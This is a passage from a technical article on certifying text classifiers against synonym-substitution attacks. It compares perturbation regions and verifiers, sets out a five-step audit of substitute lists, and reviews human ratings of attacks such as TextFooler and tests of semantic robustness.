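| Training | Robot, cubes | Robot, word-edit boxes | Medical, cubes | Medical, Polyjuice boxes |
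|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.79 | 11.69 | 37.96 | 61.57 |
| Augmented | 0.24 | 11.30 | 5.77 | 38.22 |
| Adversarial, over cubes | 18.46 | 41.93 | 62.57 | 66.22 |
| Adversarial, over boxes | 12.17 | 45.12 | 57.45 | 82.24 |

For each kind of region, the network trained on that kind had the highest share of regions verified. On the robot data, training over cubes gave almost the same result on the word-edit boxes as training over the boxes, so most of the gain there came from adversarial training in general. Shape made a larger difference on the medical data. Adding altered sentences to the training data did not help and usually reduced the share of verified regions. Training over the boxes lowered accuracy on unaltered test sentences by only about one percentage point.

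The advantage on the medical data depends on the verifier. With ERAN, the network trained over cubes did slightly better on the Polyjuice boxes (59.76%) than the network trained over the boxes (57.36%).

Casadio and colleagues also ran four verifiers on the same boxes and the same type of network, trained over the Polyjuice boxes. CORA verified 29.10% of the boxes, ERAN 57.36%, Marabou 82.24% and α,β-CROWN 88.41%. This 59-point spread is larger than most of the differences between shapes in these experiments, so verification rates from papers that use different verifiers are weak evidence of which region is better.

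CORA also accepts zonotopes, and its rate rose from 29.10% to 55.73% when it used them instead of boxes. Marabou and α,β-CROWN, the stronger verifiers, do not support zonotopes, so Casadio and colleagues could not test whether the tighter shape would help them too.

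## Checking what a set admits and leaves out

The smallest cubes that Casadio and colleagues tested had the best verification rates but contained almost no new sentences. Certified accuracy alone doesn't reveal this problem, so a perturbation set is worth inspecting before proving anything over it. This requires the substitute lists, the classifier's word vectors and a few hundred test texts. A program can automate most of this inspection, but people have to read some of the lists and judge a sample of the substitutes.

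### An audit in five steps

1. Compare the ball's radius with the distance to the nearest word. For each word in the test texts, find the nearest other word in the vocabulary, using the same norm as the ball, and divide ε by that distance. If the ratio is below 1 for nearly every word, the certificate covers no substitution. The certified ball around the toy word "good" has a ratio of 0.08/0.5, or 0.16.

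2. Count the vocabulary words inside each region. For a box, compare each coordinate with its limits. For a convex hull, a linear program can look for non-negative weights that sum to 1 and reproduce the word's vector. Use the vectors around which the program draws the region, which may come from a learned layer. If a listed word lies outside, a proof over the region does not cover the list. If an unlisted word with the opposite label lies inside, no classifier that labels both words correctly can pass.

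3. List the antonyms among the substitutes. WordNet supplies antonyms for each sense of a word, and any match for an opinion word is a bad result for a sentiment classifier. Finding none means little if the lists come from counter-fitted vectors, which WordNet's antonyms helped to shape, so someone should also read the lists for common words. Reading also turns up errors of other kinds. In a news text that Chiang and Lee reproduce, TextFooler replaced "arthritis" with "bursitis" and "Singapore" with "Malaysia".

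4. Count the words with no substitutes, both in the vocabulary and at the positions of the test texts. A high share means that much of each certificate is trivial. To see whether this matters, delete every replaceable word and train a classifier on the rest. If it still predicts the label well, a model can earn certificates by relying on words that no attack may change.

5. Have people judge a sample in context. Draw the substitutes at random from the lists and not from successful attacks, because the certificate covers every listed word. Ask whether the change preserves the meaning, and separately what label the text deserves. Include some texts in which every replaceable word has changed at once. An average answer short of "agree" on meaning is a warning. A different label is a failure of the set, whatever the classifier does.

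The raters need precise definitions. When two evaluators judged altered sentences for Casadio and colleagues, one counted spelling mistakes as bad grammar and the other did not. Existing benchmarks can supplement the ratings. *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution* (2025) uses three, LS07, CoInCo and Swords, which list reference substitutes for words in particular sentences. An auditor can check what share of a word list appears among these substitutes, though a missing word may still be acceptable.

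### Why two-dimensional pictures mislead

The neighbour box of the toy word "good" contains both unlisted words, "bad" and "long". A rough calculation, which does not come from a published study, suggests that a box around a few words need not take in many others when the vectors have many dimensions. Two-dimensional drawings, including one by Jia and colleagues, can give the impression that it always will.

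Take m words and look at one coordinate. If a new word's value comes from the same distribution as theirs, independently, it is equally likely to have any of the m + 1 ranks from smallest to largest. It falls outside the interval only if it is the smallest or the largest, so it falls inside with probability

(m − 1)/(m + 1).

For a word and its eight neighbours, m = 9 and the probability is 0.8 for each coordinate. If the d coordinates are also independent, the new word is inside the whole box with probability 0.8ᵈ. The last column applies this to a vocabulary of 50,000 words.

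| Numbers per word | Probability of being inside | Expected words inside |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 32,000 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 16,400 |
| 50 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.7 |
| 300 | about 10⁻²⁹ | practically none |

Real vectors break both assumptions. Neighbours cluster, so their box is narrower than a box around nine random words and keeps more unrelated words out. Coordinates are also correlated, which lets more unrelated words in. If all 300 coordinates rose and fell together, the probability would stay at 0.8. The second step of the audit replaces the estimate with a count.

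In 300 dimensions, most of the extra points a bounding box admits probably belong to no word. A failed proof is then more likely to come from one of these points, or from loose bounds, than from an antonym inside the box. In the five-dimensional vectors that La Malfa and colleagues used for their robust explanations, the box is much more likely to contain words that aren't on the neighbour list.

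Adding dimensions does not keep unwanted words out of a ball, because a ball that reaches the furthest listed word contains every nearer word. In ordinary GloVe, "cheaper" comes before "costly" among the nearest neighbours of "expensive" by cosine distance. If all vectors have the same norm, any l2 ball centred on "expensive" that includes "costly" also includes "cheaper".

### What human judges make of the substitutes

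Human ratings of substitution attacks vary widely, partly because researchers ask different questions. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, reports similarity scores of 0.91 for film-review sentences and 0.86 for SNLI. The judges chose between similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) and dissimilar (0).

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, object that people may call two texts similar because they differ in only a few words. They asked people how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed 4 as the lowest acceptable average. Texts altered by TextFooler averaged 3.28, and those altered by the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70. In one review, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling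 and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

The altered texts were also less grammatical. LanguageTool, a grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic algorithm's. Across 3,115 examples, "a" appeared before a plural noun 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered texts. Judges shown a shuffled mix of real and altered sentences told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

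Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's rules. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of at least 0.98 between sentence vectors, and rejected any text in which LanguageTool detected new errors. The table gives results for BERT classifiers. "MR" refers to single sentences from film reviews, and "MNLI" is a second sentence-pair task.

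| Dataset | Meaning, before | Meaning, after | Attack success, before (%) | Attack success, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0 | 13.9 |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2 | 5.3 |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6 | 10.6 |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| MNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1 | 14.8 |

The word-similarity threshold reduced the attack's success rate the most. Removing it raised success on IMDB back to 87.1%, compared with 45.0% when the sentence threshold was removed and 15.0% when the grammar checker was removed. The search algorithm mattered far less. On MR, replacing TextFooler's search with the genetic one raised success from 91.1% to 95.0% under the loose rules and from 10.6% to 12.0% under the strict ones. A published success rate therefore depends at least as much on the permitted substitutes as on the classifier.

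The fall does not prove that classifiers withstand every valid substitution, because a strict threshold removes good synonyms and keeps other forms of the same word, as Chiang and Lee showed. The example at the front of Morris and colleagues' paper is a real error caused by such a change of form. BERT correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" negative, then switched to positive when "films" replaced "film".

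### From single words to whole texts

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, had crowd workers judge individual substitutions from four attacks on BERT. For each attack, the workers rated 100 word pairs without context and another 100 inside an 11-word stretch of text. They rated how much they agreed that the change preserved the meaning on a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 means "somewhat agree".

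| Attack | Source of substitutes | Words alone | In context | Above 5 in context (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | counter-fitted vectors | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24 |
| PWWS | WordNet | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13 |
| BERT-Attack | masked language model | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7 |
| BAE | masked language model | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3 |

Most attacks change several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated how often every change in a successful attack is acceptable. If a single substitution is valid with probability q, and an attack changes i words with probability p(i), the estimate is

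Σ p(i)·qⁱ.

TextFooler's q is 0.24, so a text is valid 24% of the time with one change, 5.8% with two and 1.4% with three. Averaged over the actual numbers of changes, the share of successful attacks that were valid was about 4% for TextFooler and about 1% for BAE.

The formula treats the substitutions in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes the estimate too high, since readers are less likely to accept many changes together than each one alone. But the estimate could also be too low. If some texts are easier to alter than others, good substitutions will cluster in those texts, and more texts will be valid throughout than the formula predicts. The low ratings are harder to dismiss. Attacks picked the rated words, which may be worse than the average listed word, but a certificate has to cover those words too.

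Hauser and colleagues required a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 between the counter-fitted vectors of each word and its replacement. Adding this one rule to the three attacks that lacked it removed most of their successes. On AG News, the success rate fell from 65.0% to 16.4% for PWWS, from 79.4% to 20.7% for BERT-Attack and from 14.3% to 0.3% for BAE.

But a classifier only has to get the label right, and substitution changes the label less often than the meaning. In the study by Alzantot and colleagues, 92.3% of volunteers' answers still matched the original label. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), annotators kept the same sentiment label after a synonym swap for 85% of the original examples and 71% of the altered examples on which the swap fooled the classifier. Some of the disagreement may be ordinary inconsistency between readers. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), however, concludes that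 most attack methods often produce unnatural language and do not properly preserve the label.

The choice between the two standards depends on the task. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates Modern from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. For a sentiment classifier, replacing "Singapore" with "Malaysia" changes the facts but not the label.

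### Word sense and context

People rate PWWS's and TextFooler's substitutions almost equally when they see only the two words, but in context PWWS's rating drops by 1.13 points and TextFooler's by 0.41. The WordNet substitutes that PWWS uses are often synonyms for a different sense of the word. Chiang and Lee matched only about a fifth of PWWS's substitutions to the right sense, and they reproduce two news texts that it altered. In one, "around the world" becomes "around the cosmos", and a scientist analyses a politician's "lineage" instead of his blood. In the other, "A company" becomes "amp company", presumably because "A" can stand for ampere.

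Substitutes from a masked language model are instead rated slightly higher in context, because the model generates them to fit the sentence, but their ratings are still the lowest of the four.

Frozen lists can take word sense into account. The list S(x, i) belongs to a position in a particular text, so a program can first identify the sense of the word there and then collect synonyms for that sense only, as Chiang and Lee recommend. A list that depends only on the word has to cover all the word's senses. Certification works the same way with sense-specific lists, since they are still fixed in advance.

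The problem also arises with large language models. *CluCERT* (2025), a method for certifying them, starts from WordNet and adds embedding neighbours and specialised word lists. Combining sources broadens coverage, but an invalid word from any source enters the set unless a later step removes it.

### Changes that no word-for-word list contains

A set built from one word list per position contains only texts with the same number of words as the original, in the same order except for substitutions. *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy* (2025) alters the sentence "John said he did not like the cake she baked" in several ways that show these limits.

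| Change | Altered part | Possible in a word-for-word set |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "did not enjoy the cake" | yes, if "enjoy" is listed |
| Insertion | "did not really like the cake" | no |
| Deletion | "the cake baked" | no |
| Reordering | "John he said did not" | only if the lists happen to allow it |
| Removal of negation | "he liked the cake" | no |

Inserting "really" shifts every later word by one position. The set would contain the new text only if each later position listed the word before it and the text could grow by a word. Jia and colleagues list insertions and deletions as future work. Regions around whole sentences, like those in the previous section, have no separate slot for each word, so they can include such edits.

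A second difficulty is that removing a negation should usually reverse a sentiment label, but robustness is defined as keeping the same label throughout the set. Even if the set included texts of different lengths, this definition would require the prediction to stay the same when it should change.

A set that replaces each word with one other word can leave out good substitutes for multi-word expressions and admit bad ones. It leaves out "tolerate" as a substitute for "put up with", because that replaces three words with one. It also allows the parts of an expression to be replaced separately, which may destroy the expression. In the news text about arthritis, TextFooler changed "United States" to "United Nations". "Nations" is a reasonable substitute for "States" in some sentences, but not in that name.

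Paraphrase combines all of these changes. *The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021) points out that a classifier may be robust at "the movie was good", and so handle "the film was nice", but still misclassify "an enjoyable thriller". Tests of a detector for AI-written text suggest that the difference between synonym substitution and paraphrase matters in practice. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) reports that the detector's accuracy stayed above 0.80 on most datasets even at high rates of synonym substitution, but fell more sharply when a program paraphrased whole sentences.

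### Testing linguistic rules

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska propose semantic robustness as an alternative to both balls and lists. They start from a linguistic rule R, which takes a text s and produces a set of new texts that show a particular phenomenon, such as negation. An ideal judge, which they call an oracle, must be able to label every new text. Let p be the classifier's performance on the task and p′ its performance on the new texts. The classifier is semantically robust at s if

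E[p′] ≥ p − τ,

where E is the average over the new texts and τ is a small tolerance. The correct label may differ from the original one, so the definition can require a prediction to change.

A rule can also swap words for their neighbours, so the same definition covers word substitution. The definition matches ordinary robustness exactly only if p = 1 and τ = 0. Otherwise, it uses an average, which allows some failures that ordinary robustness would not.

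The templates written for the experiments have slots for names, film genres, adverbs and opinion words. The shallow negation templates, which exclude nested negations, produce sentences such as "This horror movie is not very boring" (positive). One mixed-sentiment template has praise for an actor followed by condemnation of the film, and one sarcasm template is a request to throw the film into the ocean.

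Four types of small network, each with about 90% accuracy on SST-2, did little better than guessing on these sentences, and sometimes did worse than guessing. BERT was equally accurate on SST-2 but did much better on them. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with 20 networks of each small type.

| Phenomenon | Small networks | Best small network after extra training | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow negation | 40–48 | 64 | 79 |
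| Mixed sentiment | 47–55 | 64 | 70 |
| Sarcasm | 47–56 | 62 | 85 |

The extra training used real examples of each phenomenon from an existing collection. Only LSTMs and self-attention networks improved much, and only when the examples were weighted heavily enough. Weighting them too heavily made all the networks worse. In a separate test with 30 fully connected networks, training on negation raised accuracy on unseen negated sentences from 49.2% to 54.9% and lowered accuracy on SST-2 from 90.4% to 88.4%.

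Some template labels are debatable. The slots also allow "This horror movie is not extremely bad", which counts as positive although many readers would take it as faint praise at best. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska therefore also tested BERT on the existing collection. It scored 86% on negation, 60% on mixed sentiment and 71% on sarcasm there, so its lead on sarcasm was partly due to the templates.

They then tested whether training for robustness in the usual sense helps, by training networks with IBP over l∞ balls of two radii and evaluating them on the same templates. The results are again in per cent.

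| Phenomenon | Network | Ordinary | IBP, ε = 0.001 | IBP, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow negation | fully connected | 40.3 | 38.5 | 42.5 |
| Shallow negation | convolutional | 37.5 | 49.5 | 47.2 |
| Mixed sentiment | fully connected | 47.1 | 29.2 | 28.2 |
| Mixed sentiment | convolutional | 47.6 | 54.0 | 44.9 |
| Sarcasm | fully connected | 51.4 | 43.3 | 44.1 |
| Sarcasm | convolutional | 48.0 | 63.5 | 16.5 |

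With IBP training, the convolutional networks improved on negation at both radii, so the results are more mixed than La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's conclusion that it gives no robustness to simple linguistic rules and sometimes makes networks worse. The 63.5% for sarcasm has a standard deviation of about 40 points, so individual networks ranged from very poor to nearly perfect.

The small radii also limit the conclusion. The embedding space was about 3.17 across, so even the larger ball reached only 0.3% of that distance in any coordinate. Such a ball may well contain no second word, and the first step of the audit would show whether it does. The experiment therefore tests training over small balls, and doesn't show how a classifier trained over lists of synonyms would handle negation.

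### Is substitution robustness necessary?

Jia and colleagues anticipate the objection that language involves more than synonyms. They call robustness to substitutions a "necessary (but not sufficient)" property of models that truly understand language. The template results and the example of "an enjoyable thriller" support the claim that it is not sufficient. The argument that it is necessary is that a model that understands language labels every text correctly, and every text in the perturbation set deserves the original label, so the model must give that label throughout the set.

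The argument fails if the second premise is false, and invalid substitutes can make it false. They do not all have the same effect:

- A substitute that changes the correct label turns the requirement upside down. A model that understands the text must fail the robustness test.
- A clumsy or ungrammatical substitute may leave the label obvious. Most readers would still take "I highly urge it" as praise, so it is reasonable to expect the same of a classifier, though the test now measures tolerance of bad English as well.
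- A substitute that leaves the text meaningless removes any correct label. Understanding then requires no particular answer, and keeping the old one is a matter of convention.

It can be hard to tell from a score whether the model made a mistake or the substitution was faulty. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) tested a language model that marks student answers, and synonym substitution reduced its reliability more than any other change, including typing errors. In two cases examined in detail, the model marked an answer wrong after the substitution had altered its meaning or broken its grammar. The model was right to change the mark if the substitution had made the answer wrong.

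The argument that understanding requires robustness also applies only to the listed texts. A model can understand every sentence in a language and still give odd outputs at points between word vectors, so understanding does not require robustness over a ball or a box.

Substitutes that change a text's correct label limit the robust accuracy that a perfect classifier can reach. Let a be the share of test texts whose perturbation set contains at least one text with a different correct label. A perfect classifier fails the robustness test on exactly those texts, so its robust accuracy is 1 − a. A classifier with certified accuracy above 1 − a must therefore mislabel some text in at least one perturbation set.

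Even rare mistakes in the lists can lower this ceiling a lot. If a text has 100 replaceable words and each word's list has an independent 1% chance of containing a word that would reverse the label, the chance that all the lists are safe is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The real figure should be higher for a long review, where a single word seldom decides the label, but many small changes can together reverse it.

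Jia and colleagues' best network had a certified accuracy of 74.2% on film reviews. If more than 25.8% of those reviews had a text in their sets whose correct label differed from the review's, some of the certificates would guarantee a wrong answer. The audit's human raters can find such texts but cannot rule them out, because they can read only a tiny sample of the 10³¹ texts in a typical review's set.
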